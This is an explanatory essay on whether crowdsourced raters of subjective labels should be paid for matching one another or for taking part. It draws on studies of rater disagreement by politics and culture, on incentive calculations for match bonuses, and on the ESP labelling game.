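# Paying Raters for Agreement or for Participation When Labels Are Subjective

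## What is being paid for when a label has no correct answer?

Data labelling means attaching human judgements to text, images or the answers of AI systems so that developers can train and test models on them. Often there is no correct answer. Suppose a company that wants a filter for offensive content shows ten people a joke about a religion and asks each whether it is offensive. Seven say no and three say yes. All ten read the joke carefully and answer honestly. Their answers are subjective labels, which are judgements that careful, honest people can disagree on without either side being mistaken.

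If the company pays raters for matching one another, the three in the minority earn less than the seven in the majority. If it pays them for doing the work, all ten earn the same. The choice can affect what the three write next time, whether they come back, and whether their answer reaches the training data.

### Requesters, platforms and raters

In crowdsourced labelling, a requester (here, the company) writes and funds the task, a platform finds people and handles the payments, and raters, paid or volunteer, supply the labels. For two decades the best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk. It opened in 2005 as a marketplace for short digital tasks that software could not yet do, and researchers and data labellers came to use it regularly (Schlosser, 2026, *‘Losing a piece of my life’*). Kauffman (2026), who worked there full time, reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers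 Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it once had more than 500,000 registered workers. Amazon closed it on 30 September 2026.

Mechanical Turk paid a rater only after the requester approved the submission or a set review period ran out, according to Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work*. A rejection cost the rater the fee and counted against the rater's approval rating, which most workers guarded "zealously".

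A requester would learn very little from a single answer to the joke, since the rater might have slipped or never read it. Requesters therefore buy several answers per item and aggregate them into one label or one distribution. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, but Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021) note that practitioners often prefer a simple majority vote or some variation on it. A majority vote labels the joke "not offensive", just as it would if all ten raters had chosen that label, whereas a distribution would keep the split of 70 to 30 per cent.

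Requesters also want to know how far their raters agree overall. The crude measure is a percentage. Ten raters make 45 pairs, and on the joke 24 of those pairs agree (21 among the seven, three among the three), or 53 per cent. The trouble with percentages is luck: two people who both find most jokes harmless will often match without having read the same joke in the same way. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this. It measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the pair actually reached:

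kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each call 30 per cent of jokes offensive, they would match on 58 per cent by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually match on 79 per cent, which is halfway from 58 to 100, kappa is 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of raters, missing data and graded scales. It is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the answers were shuffled at random across items. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for randomly shuffled answers.

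Subjective tasks tend to score low. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, and an agreement figure of 0.46 for HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech. What a low score means is harder to say. Take a thousand jokes, on every one of which the same seven people say no and the same three say yes. Observed disagreement is 47 per cent of pairs, a shuffle would give 42 per cent, and alpha comes out at about −0.11. That is worse than chance, though nobody in the pool ever wavered. Ten people tossing weighted coins would do slightly better. (A requester might well suspect that three people who always answer yes are not reading, which is part of the difficulty.)

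Detailed instructions can raise agreement among raters, as they did in machine translation work cited by Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far when they argue in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, that high agreement scores require eliminating the raters or labels that diverge. But for the joke, instructions can raise agreement only by telling raters whose standard of offence to apply.

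### Four points at which a view can be lost

Minority views, meaning answers that fewer than half of the raters in a pool hold, can disappear before majority voting, which is the last step in the process but gets most of the blame. The three yes answers can also be lost through the reward, the rule that decides who may continue, or the later filtering of raters.

A reward for agreement influences raters before they record a label. A rater who expects to lose money by answering yes may write no, and the file then shows eight against two with no trace of the change. This is conformity, which means reporting the answer one expects others to give instead of one's own. Munir and colleagues describe a closely related behaviour among workers in the Global South, whom the threat of non-payment pushes to suppress their own cultural judgement and guess what the requester wants. Those workers are guessing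 the client's opinion rather than their fellow raters', so this is not direct evidence about bonuses for agreement, but in both cases the honest answer is lost before the label is recorded.

Eligibility rules act more slowly. Koutsos, Damle and colleagues describe in *AVeCQ* how platforms commonly give each rater a quality score, which requesters can use as an entry threshold. On Mechanical Turk, one common requirement was 5,000 accepted tasks, which *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimated took more than two months of effort to meet. The same study collected high-quality labels with a lower threshold on two tasks, though the pattern varied between them. Such a requirement doesn't depend on raters' opinions if requesters accept work based on effort, but if they accept it based on agreement, a rater who keeps dissenting takes longer to qualify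 or never does.

Filtering happens after the work is submitted. The requester may pay everyone and then remove the raters who look unreliable. If "unreliable" means "far from the others", the three raters are the obvious ones to remove. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise.

Many researchers now ask dataset builders to publish rater-level labels, the separate answer of each rater, alongside or in place of the aggregate. This preserves the disagreement that aggregation would hide, but not disagreement lost before then. Suppose seven of ten raters think the answer is no and three disagree. One of the three answers no anyway to protect a bonus, another has lost access to the task and been replaced by someone who shares the majority's opinion, and the requester deletes the third as an outlier. The published file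 is then a complete set of rater-level labels from nine raters, but every answer is no, and nobody could recover the original seven-to-three split from it.

### Consensus-based and process-based reward

A consensus-based reward is pay, points, standing or eligibility that depends on matching other raters or the final aggregate result. A process-based reward is pay, points or standing for taking part, for time spent or for the number of labels, whatever the labels say. (The second term has nothing to do with the "process rewards" that developers use to train reasoning models step by step.)

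The simplest consensus-based reward is a match bonus. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) describes a version in which every rater gets a base payment, plus a bonus if their answer matches the majority of the other raters on that item. For the joke, the seven raters who answered no would each get the bonus, because the other nine split six to three for no, while the three who answered yes would miss it, because the other nine split seven to two for no. A requester can instead dock pay for a mismatch, or refuse to pay at all.

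Mechanical Turk once had a built-in tool that let requesters refuse payment to workers who disagreed too often with the others. Amazon's *HIT Review Policies*, documentation for a version of the service's software interface that Amazon retired in 2019, describes a rule named SimplePlurality. For each question, the software computed the share of workers who gave the most popular answer. If that share exceeded a threshold, the question had an "agreed" answer, and each worker's score was the percentage of agreed questions on which that worker matched. In Amazon's example, three workers answer four questions. One worker writes "sweater" where the others write "coat", another writes "green" where the others write "blue", and all three write "large". The last question has no agreed answer because they write "Furry", "fur" and "furr". The worker who matched on all three agreed questions scores 100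 per cent, and the other two score 66. A requester who had set scores below 70 to be rejected automatically would have paid only one of the three workers.

If the agreement threshold is 60 per cent, "no" is the agreed answer for the joke, since 70 per cent of raters chose it, and each rater who said yes gets a lower score. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the joke has no agreed answer and doesn't affect anyone's score. A requester could decide whether dissent lowered workers' scores by changing one number, perhaps without thinking of it in those terms. Amazon's general advice was to reject only workers who were clearly making no effort.

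Toloka's *How to check Tolokers*, a guide from another labelling platform last updated in 2023, is more direct. It says that if three of five raters choose the same answer, "we assume it is correct", and suggests using each rater's percentage of matches to assign skill levels, control access to tasks and set rewards. A Toloka code example from the same year shows how to reject all of a rater's responses, with the public comment "Too low quality", once the rater has submitted at least ten and fewer than 60 per cent match the majority. A rater who sided with the minority on five jokes out of ten would lose payment for all ten, including the five that matched.

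Process-based rewards include a fixed sum per label (a piece rate), hourly pay and, in volunteer projects, points, leaderboard places or credit as an author of the resulting paper. Prolific, a platform that mainly serves researchers, comes close to the hourly model. It requires at least £6 or $8 an hour, recommends £9 or $12, and lets requesters add bonuses. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* allows a requester to refuse payment for failed attention checks, obvious low effort, or finishing more than three standard deviations faster than the average. If a rater only falls short of the requester's own accuracy measure, the requester may leave them out of the analysis but still has to pay them. Under these rules the three yes-raters get paid, but the requester can still filter out their answers.

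Real schemes mix process-based and consensus-based pay. A base payment with a match bonus does this, and its effect presumably depends on how much of a rater's income comes from the bonus. An hourly wage open only to raters with a high match rate is also partly consensus-based, even if every hour pays the same.

### The case for each

Someone who defends paying for agreement can argue that it discourages careless answering (labelling without reading or thinking) when there is no answer key. Requesters usually catch careless raters by slipping in questions whose answers they already know, but as Koutsos and colleagues point out, this does not work for tasks like opinion polls. A timer catches only the people who rush. Someone who clicks at random but at a believable pace differs from a conscientious rater only in the content of the answers, and the requester can compare that content only with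 other people's answers. Agreement is therefore the one available check on whether raters read the joke, and a bonus for it gives them a reason to read. Raters who dissent can still earn bonuses. If only one joke in ten splits the pool, a rater who sides with the minority on all of those can still match on the other nine.

I find the weak spot easiest to see in a comparison.

On this joke, someone clicking at random would match the majority about half the time, while the three people who answer yes after honest, careful thought would never match it. The bonus was designed for tasks with a correct answer that careful raters can converge on, such as the example in *Learning to Incentivize* of judging whether a picture of cells contains cancer cells.

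Paying for participation does not penalise an honest minority answer. A yes takes as long to give as a no and earns the same, so raters have no financial reason to misreport their opinions, and the requester does not need to know in advance which items will divide people. The drawback is that careless answers also earn the same, and a piece rate favours whoever clicks fastest. Higher pay won't necessarily help. Mechanical Turk workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reported that very high pay attracts spammers, and that attentive workers then have to hurry before the tasks run out. Participation pay needs some check on carelessness that does not rely on agreement.

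### Disagreement as error and as information

How much weight each case deserves depends on what the three yes answers represent. Fleisig and colleagues describe a longstanding approach to labelling in which each item has one true label and raters are an imperfect way to find it. Under this approach, disagreement is a fault in the task or the rater. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces a well-known statistical version to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979. The model assumes a hidden correct label for each item and a pattern of errors for each rater, and estimates both together from the answers. If it were fitted to many jokes like this one, it would probably settle on "not offensive" and treat the three raters who said yes as error-prone.

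Fleisig and colleagues think confusion over the word "bias" sustains this. A rater whose answers lie far from the group's average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. If the three raters belong to the religion in the joke and know how people use such jokes against them, the average answer may be the prejudiced one.

The later view, perspectivism, treats variation among raters as a possible source of information. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, which considers several perspectives only while collecting labels, from a strong form, which carries them through to the model's output. Perspectivists still consider some answers wrong. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, a rater might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". They also concede that their methods will see limited use until someone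 finds ways to maintain data quality without discarding disagreement.

What is being paid for also depends on the requester's purpose. Fleisig and colleagues borrow a distinction between prescriptive labelling, in which raters apply strict guidelines, and descriptive labelling, in which they give their own opinions. If a company has written down what it counts as offensive and wants raters to apply that definition, it can fairly pay for agreement, because a mismatch probably means that somebody misread the rule. But if it wants to know how people take the joke, a match bonus pays raters to predict one another instead of giving their own opinions.

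Even then, some of the disagreement it collects will be noise. Xu and Jurgens separate systematic disagreement, which follows stable differences between people or groups, from random variation. They cite a study in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. One of the three raters who said yes might say no on another day, and one or two of the seven who said no might say yes. A single round of answers cannot show which raters would change their answers.

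## How much disagreement between raters reflects culture or politics?

If the three people who called the joke offensive had made a mistake, a bonus for agreement would do the dataset very little harm. The worry about losing minority views only makes sense if a good part of the disagreement is systematic.

### Asking the same people twice

The most direct test is to ask raters the same questions again once they have forgotten their answers. The 25 per cent figure that Xu and Jurgens cite comes from such a test, *Consistency is Key* (2023), in which American raters labelled 50 texts for each of four language tasks and were asked to label them again two weeks later. Sixteen of the 30 people who started finished both rounds. On whether a text was offensive, two different raters gave the same answer 68.3 per cent of the time. A single rater repeated their own earlier answer only slightly more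 often, 74.4 per cent of the time.

A rough calculation suggests that differences in perspective explain only a minority of the disagreement. Raters disagreed with each other 31.7 per cent of the time and with their own past answers 25.6 per cent of the time. If each rater has a fixed probability of calling a given text offensive and answers independently each time, dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of disagreement that arises within individuals, about 81 per cent. Stable differences between raters, whether political, cultural or personal, would account for the other 19 per cent.

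That number is uncertain because it comes from only sixteen people, all living in one country, and the researchers had picked texts that earlier raters had split on, which are probably harder to feel sure about. But other work suggests something similar. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored how subjective texts were and later rescored some of them, including texts on which they had differed widely. Their second scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores.

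Raters are more consistent with themselves on some tasks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to judge how similar two AI responses were, and showed them some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Their repeat ratings were very consistent, but they agreed much less with one another. Alpha was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, although 81.5 per cent of those comparisons differed by no more than one point on a five-point scale. Such stable disagreement need not reflect culture, because some people may just use the scale differently.

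Raters who answer inconsistently can still have a real difference of opinion. Someone who would call the joke offensive on seven days out of ten differs from someone who would do so on three, even though each will sometimes give the other's usual answer. Detecting this difference requires many answers from each rater.

### Political and national differences

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, the best-known study of how politics affects ratings, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 American workers on Mechanical Turk rate the same 15 social media posts. Five were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The more conservative a rater was, the less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and the less racist (−0.44) they found the anti-Black posts. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs correlated more strongly with both ratings (−0.51 and −0.57). A rater's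 own race mattered less. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and White raters gave them 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly on whether the posts were racist.

The political difference was reversed on the posts in African American English, which conservative raters were more likely to find toxic. Averaging all 15 posts together would have cancelled out part of the disagreement.

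Sap and colleagues also ran a second study that was more like ordinary labelling work, in which 173 raters labelled 571 posts, with six raters per post. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but political leaning was not a significant predictor.

Regional differences look weaker than one might expect. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate the offensiveness of 4,554 English-language comments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among raters from the same region was between 0.09 and 0.14, depending on the region, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 between raters from different regions. A requester who knows that somebody lives in Western Europe can therefore predict very little about how they will rate a particular comment.

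Some comments divided the regions. One asked whether growing American support for things like abortion and same-sex marriage changed "God's law". Most raters in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions found it offensive, and most in the other four did not. Single examples like this are weak evidence, because a region could have as few as three raters on a comment, and if a coin toss determined each region's verdict, the eight regions would split four against four 27 per cent of the time. Comparing types of comment is more convincing. Davani and colleagues found that comments mentioning religious, sexual or gender groups divided the regions significantly more than randomly selected ones, even though they drew the random ones from comments that earlier raters had disagreed about.

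Politics also affects how people judge requests to AI systems. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Liberal raters gave lower harm scores, as did men and more educated people, while those with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. How important religion was to a rater did not predict their scores by itself. (Liberals were the more alarmed group in the study of anti-Black posts, so neither side is simply touchier.)

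In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), high scores from groups that considered religion important corresponded least to high severity. But "severity" there meant the crowd's collective judgement, so the scores of any group with an unusual view of harm would correspond poorly to it.

Raters in different countries can give different scores overall without disagreeing about the thing under study. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people in Nigeria rated AI replies higher than people in India, who rated them higher than people in the United States and the United Kingdom. But when an AI behaved like a companion, for instance by claiming a personal relationship with the user, ratings moved in the same direction in all four countries, and the reactions did not differ significantly.

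### What demographics fail to predict

If group membership drove disagreement, knowing a rater's background should help predict their labels. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters that covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each rater's label from the text alone, then from the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the rater's ID number, or both.

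For raters whose other answers were in the model's training data, the demographic attributes helped a little and the identification number helped much more. For new raters, the attributes barely helped, and the number couldn't help because the model had no earlier answers to link it to. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the attributes' earlier gains came mostly from raters with a unique combination of attributes. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her just as a number would. For raters with common profiles, the attributes brought no consistent improvement.

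This is strong evidence against using those four attributes as a stand-in for what people think, but it does not settle how much disagreement reflects culture or politics, because all the raters were American and the data did not include political leaning. Fleisig and colleagues list other studies with conflicting results. In one, race helped predict ratings of hate speech, gender and education did not, and social media use and opinions about online toxicity helped a great deal.

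Demographic findings are inconsistent across studies, and gender is one example. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), men and women did not differ in how humanlike they found a chatbot, but countries fell into two distinct clusters.

Nationality is a crude stand-in for values too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between AI answers that the researchers had generated and hand-curated to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. In every country most people sat near the middle, but substantial numbers preferred each combination of values.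 Some of that spread is probably chance, because each participant saw only about seven prompts on each dimension, and someone picking answers at random would often land well away from the middle. Still, a dataset with one "Indian view" and one "French view" would misrepresent many Indians and French people.

### Dividing up the variation

These results seem to conflict, largely because their percentages are shares of different quantities. Political leaning has a correlation of −0.44 with ratings in one study, while demographic and psychological traits together explain 2.3 per cent of the variation in Li and colleagues' data, or 6.9 per cent when combinations of traits are included.

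Researchers commonly divide up ratings with a multilevel model, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item effect + rater effect + remainder

The item effect reflects how offensive people generally find a text, and the rater effect reflects how strict a rater generally is. The remainder is everything else, including accidental errors. To measure the influence of culture, a researcher adds a term for the rater's cultural group to this sum and checks how much the unexplained differences between raters shrink.

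Suppose two groups of equal size rate ten jokes from 0 to 10. On nine of the jokes the groups give the same average rating. The tenth is about a religion, and one group averages 8 while the other averages 2. The total variance of the ratings is 9, and it divides up like this:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some jokes are more offensive than others | 3.00 | 33% |
| One group is stricter on average | 0.09 | 1% |
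| The groups react differently to particular jokes | 0.81 | 9% |
| Some people are stricter than others in their group | 1.50 | 17% |
| People have their own stable reactions to particular jokes | 1.60 | 18% |
| The same person answers differently on another day | 2.00 | 22% |

The two group figures follow from the set-up, and the other figures are assumptions. Over all ten jokes, the groups differ by 0.6 points on average, so each group's average is 0.3 from the overall mean, and 0.3 squared is 0.09. On the tenth joke, each group is 3 points from that joke's mean. Squaring 3 gives 9, averaging over the ten jokes gives 0.9, and subtracting the 0.09 already counted leaves 0.81.

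So the average group effect explains 1 per cent of the variation. On the tenth joke alone, group membership explains 64 per cent, and if the remaining spread is roughly bell-shaped, about nine in ten members of each group fall on their group's side of the midpoint. A correlation from five anti-Black posts resembles the second calculation, because the posts share a topic that divides people politically and averaging five answers reduces the effect of accidental rating errors. A percentage from 150 varied prompts is closer to the first calculation.

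The last two rows of the table are also easy to confuse. Unless raters answer the same item twice, a researcher cannot tell a stable personal reaction from a change of mind, and both are counted in the remainder.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found both patterns in real data. They searched 1,062 papers and found only eight safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. They assigned raters to cultural zones, such as Latin America, using a map of national values based on the World Values Survey. Adding the zone to the model reduced the variance between raters by 5 per cent on average. (In the example, the variance would fall from 1.59 to 1.50, about 6 per cent.) Age, gender and ethnicity reduced the variance by about as much. In six of the eight datasets, cultural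 zone still improved the predictions after they had accounted for demographics.

They then looked for items that people in only one part of the map considered unsafe. They divided the map into four quadrants, according to whether a country's values are more traditional or secular, and whether they put more weight on survival or self-expression. For each item, they estimated the probability that most people in one quadrant would call it unsafe while most people in every other quadrant would call it safe, and counted the item as culturally sensitive if that probability exceeded 0.5.

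About 10 per cent of items qualified in most of the datasets. One was a comment telling the Roman Catholic Church to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries thought it harmful, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. If those were the only two groups to rate it, the probability is 0.98.

Many other items must have qualified as sensitive on much weaker evidence. An item qualifies if two of three raters in one quadrant call it unsafe and none of three in another does, which gives a probability of 0.64 and could easily happen by chance. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers the share of sensitive items to about 3 per cent. But the definition leaves out items that split the quadrants two against two, so the true share of culturally divisive items could be higher than either figure.

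Because the differences are concentrated in a few jokes, a bonus for matching other raters could barely change the labels on nine jokes out of ten and still pay one group to misreport its opinion on the tenth.

### Where the majority comes from

The majority view among raters also depends on whom the requester recruits. Suppose 90 per cent of a religious community finds the joke offensive, and 20 per cent of everyone else does. If the community makes up 60 per cent of a country's population, 62 per cent of the country is offended. But if it makes up only 15 per cent of the rater pool, about three raters in ten will say yes, as in the original example. The three who lose the match bonus would then be reporting what most of the country thinks. Most raters would say yes only if the community made up more than about 43 per cent of the pool.

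Real rater pools are often lopsided. Fleisig and colleagues cite survey data showing that American workers on Mechanical Turk were disproportionately white and young. Sap and colleagues screened for political diversity, but their main sample was still 59 per cent liberal and 29 per cent conservative. In one dataset that Saakyan and colleagues examined, 97 per cent of raters came from a single cultural zone. Standard aggregation methods do not correct for this. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) report that in a simulated pool with an 80/20 split, such methods recovered the larger group's labels but missed more of the smaller group's as the two groups disagreed more often.

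*PLURAL* (2026), a dataset of values from around the world, sought people in five countries to evaluate its models but had to drop Malaysia and Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there. Even where raters can be recruited, they may not represent opinion in their country. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported a high level of English, and fluent English speakers on an online panel in Egypt or Brazil probably differ from their neighbours in other ways.

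Pay can distort what raters report about themselves. Saakyan and colleagues treat country of birth as more reliable than nationality, partly because raters with several nationalities may report whichever earns them the highest wages.

### When disagreement counts as a perspective

Honest disagreement can have causes other than a difference in values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes: operational failures, such as judging the user's question when the task was to judge the reply; ambiguity in the policy; and value pluralism, such as different views on sexual content. Clearer instructions could remove most of the disagreement from the first two. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses a broader category, plausible variation, which also includes cases where a rater is unsure or where several answers are correct. Some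 of those answers are valid without expressing an outlook that a dataset could represent.

As a working definition, an answer reflects a perspective if the rater understood the question, would probably give the same answer again, and has a reason they would stand by. The rater doesn't have to share that perspective with a demographic group. Group patterns are useful evidence of a perspective because random slips should not correlate with raters' politics or religion, but the results of Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that much stable disagreement is personal.

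It is harder to say whether a rater's general strictness reflects culture or politics. For *DisaBench* (2026), four raters judged prompts for harm to disabled people. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. On a numerical scale, a researcher could subtract each rater's average and find that they largely agree. With a yes-or-no label, the strict rater and the lenient one give opposite answers. The requester would have to ask them to find out whether they disagree about what is acceptable or only about what a 4 means.

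Asking raters for reasons also helps catch mistakes. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), raters labelled the logical relation between sentences, explained each label, and later judged whether the explanations were valid. Agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels that raters rejected on rereading their own work, and to 0.69 when they also used other raters' judgments. For subjective labels, relying on raters' reviews of their own work is safer, because letting others remove explanations they find unconvincing could eliminate an unpopular opinion as easily as a mistake.

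*Consistency is Key* proposes sorting items by how much raters agree with one another and with their own earlier answers. If raters disagree with one another but repeat their own answers, the disagreement probably reflects different perspectives. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous, or the work is poor. On the offensiveness task, 18 per cent of items fell into the first category and 30 per cent into the second. Two specialists then read the items and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The specialists agreed only weakly with each other (0.26), and their classifications did not match the pattern of the raters' answers.

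Nobody can reliably tell from one disputed label whether it reflects the rater's perspective. A rater's answers over many items are easier to interpret. If a rater objects to most jokes about one religion, does so again a month later, and answers much like everyone else on the other jokes, they are very unlikely to be clicking at random.

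## What does a bonus for agreement lead raters to do?

Suppose a rater thinks the joke about her religion is offensive and would think so again next month. The company pays her ten cents if her answer matches that of one other rater chosen at random. She guesses that 30 per cent of the other raters will call the joke offensive. She therefore has a 30 per cent chance of the bonus if she answers honestly and a 70 per cent chance if she lies, so lying earns her four cents more on average.

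### What a switch is worth

If the bonus is B and she expects a share q of the other raters to give her answer, honesty earns her Bq on average and the opposite answer earns her B(1 − q). Her gain from switching is

B(1 − q) − Bq = B(1 − 2q)

This is positive whenever she expects to be in the minority. Researchers call such rules output agreement because the payment depends only on whether two people's answers match.

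Many requesters instead compare each rater with the majority of the others. To earn the bonus with an honest yes, she would then need at least five of the other nine raters to say yes. If each does so independently with a probability of 0.3, this happens about 10 per cent of the time. She earns about one cent on average if she answers honestly and about nine if she lies, so the gain from lying doubles to eight cents.

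| Share of others she expects to agree with her | Gain from switching if she must match one random rater | Gain from switching if she must match the majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 cents | 10.0 cents |
| 20% | 6.0 cents | 9.6 cents |
| 30% | 4.0 cents | 8.0 cents |
| 40% | 2.0 cents | 4.7 cents |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −2.0 cents | −4.7 cents |

When the bonus depends on matching the majority, dissenters have more to gain by switching their labels in larger groups. With 99 other raters, someone who expects 45 per cent of them to agree with her would gain nearly seven cents by switching, compared with one cent if she had to match a single person. Requesters still have a financial reason to pay for matching the majority. *Learning to Incentivize* proves that, with enough raters, this bonus produces the same effort for a smaller total payment.

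The rater's answer depends on what she believes about the others. If most of her friends share her religion, she may guess that 60 per cent of raters will object to the joke, so she expects an honest yes to give her the better chance of the bonus. She will keep answering yes as long as she overestimates how many raters agree with her, even though she misses the bonus more often than she expects. If the requester shows raters how often they match the others, she loses this reason to answer honestly.

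### Conforming or leaving

Four cents may or may not be enough to make somebody lie. Some people would give up more than that to say what they think, while others would adjust their answers and hardly notice.

When some raters in the minority switch to the majority answer, the others lose more by answering honestly. Suppose 30 of 100 raters find the joke offensive, and the amounts they would give up to answer honestly are spread evenly from nothing to 12 cents. Each rater has to match one other. At first the 30 expect 30 per cent of raters to say yes, so switching to no is worth four cents, and the ten who would give up less than that say no. If the raters find out that only 20 people said yes, switching is worth six cents on the next joke like it, and five more say no. The number of yes answers falls from 30 to 20 to 15 and eventually settles at 10, because switching is then worth eight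 cents and everyone who still says yes would give up more than that to answer honestly.

If the amounts raters were willing to give up were spread evenly from zero to ten cents, the yes answers would shrink by 40 per cent each round until none were left. These numbers are invented, and the process works only if raters learn how others answered, or at least anticipate it. But the requester would see agreement rise from one batch to the next, just as it would if raters were getting better at the task.

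The company can also lose her answer if she stays honest and leaves. Suppose it pays a base of ten cents a joke on top of the ten-cent bonus, and raters get through 60 jokes an hour, all as divisive as this one. A rater who always sides with the majority earns an average of 17 cents a joke, or $10.20 an hour, while she earns 13 cents, or $7.80 an hour. If another task on the platform pays $9 an hour, only she has a reason to switch.

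This kind of attrition depends heavily on the mix of items. If only one joke in ten is divisive and everybody agrees about the rest, the majority rater earns $11.82 an hour and the minority rater earns $11.58. Few people would leave over 24 cents. The temptation to conform doesn't shrink in the same way, because switching her answer on the divisive joke is still worth four cents. Attrition is therefore most worrying in tasks filled with controversial material, as hate speech datasets often are, while conformity is a concern in any task that has some.

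Attrition is also easier to notice than conformity. If the requester has kept the earlier answers of raters who quit, it can check whether they had disagreed more than those who stayed. A rater who conformed from the first item looks like any other rater.

### The ESP game

Output agreement became popular through a game. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) described a website that paired strangers at random and showed both the same picture. The players couldn't communicate. Each typed words until both had typed the same one, which earned them points and moved them on to the next picture. They had two and a half minutes to get through 15 pictures. Players were asked only to "think like each other", not to describe the picture. Since the picture was all that two strangers had in common, the word they agreed on usually described it.

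Von Ahn and Dabbish kept a word as a label only if both players typed it. In their example, one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", the other types "handbag" and then "purse", and the picture gets the label "purse". Jain and Parkes (2013) report in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* that by July 2008 at least 200,000 people had played and the game had collected more than 50 million labels. Google ran a version of the game as the Google Image Labeler.

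The labels were accurate but rather dull. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, looked at about 14,500 labelled images from Google's version of the game and found that 81 per cent of those labelled "guy" were also labelled "man". Colours made up more than 10 per cent of the labels. They point out that a player who recognises an oak gains nothing by typing "oak", because a stranger is much more likely to type "tree", "leaves" or "green". When people can answer in their own words, almost every specific answer is a minority answer, even if everyone would accept it as true once they saw it.

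Von Ahn and Dabbish had expected something like this, so they made each agreed word a taboo word that later players of the same image could not use. This produced more labels, but it also made players' next guesses much easier to predict. Robertson and colleagues wrote a program that played without looking at the image and guessed only from the taboo words and which labels tend to occur together. When "car" and "suv" were taboo, it tried "wheels" and "vehicle" and then matched its partner on "truck". Over 205 games, it agreed with the human player on 69 per cent of images, and on 81 per cent of those with at least one taboo word.

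Jain and Parkes show that players who behave this way are responding sensibly to the scoring. In their model, each player chooses between making little effort, by thinking only of common words, and making more effort, by searching a wider vocabulary. Each then decides which words to type first. If every match earns the same points and players want to match quickly, it is an equilibrium for both to make little effort and type the most common words first, meaning neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Little effort is the best reply even to a partner who is trying hard, as long as that partner also types common words first. When players prefer matches on rare words, as they might if those earned more points, the result can reverse.

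Google varied the points from 50 to 150 depending on how specific a label was, but Robertson and colleagues thought the difference was too small. When their program played for points instead of matches, its first word stayed the same 95 per cent of the time.

Agreement pay may have encouraged stereotypes as well as clichés, because two strangers can easily think of the same stereotype. Otterbacher (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Stereotypes*, studied the language of labels from the game. Otterbacher's *Social Cues, Social Biases* (2018) summarizes that study and reports that people used more subjective and evaluative words for images of women than for images of men.

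But people also stereotype when nobody pays them to agree. In the 2018 experiment, Mechanical Turk workers got a flat dollar for describing each picture of a bartender, firefighter or police officer. Some of them also saw three "popular tags" ("smile", "strong" and "clever") that the researcher had made up. Without the tags, workers used more subjective words for white bartenders than for Black ones, but showed no such difference for the other two jobs. With the tags, they also used more subjective words for male bartenders and firefighters than for female ones.

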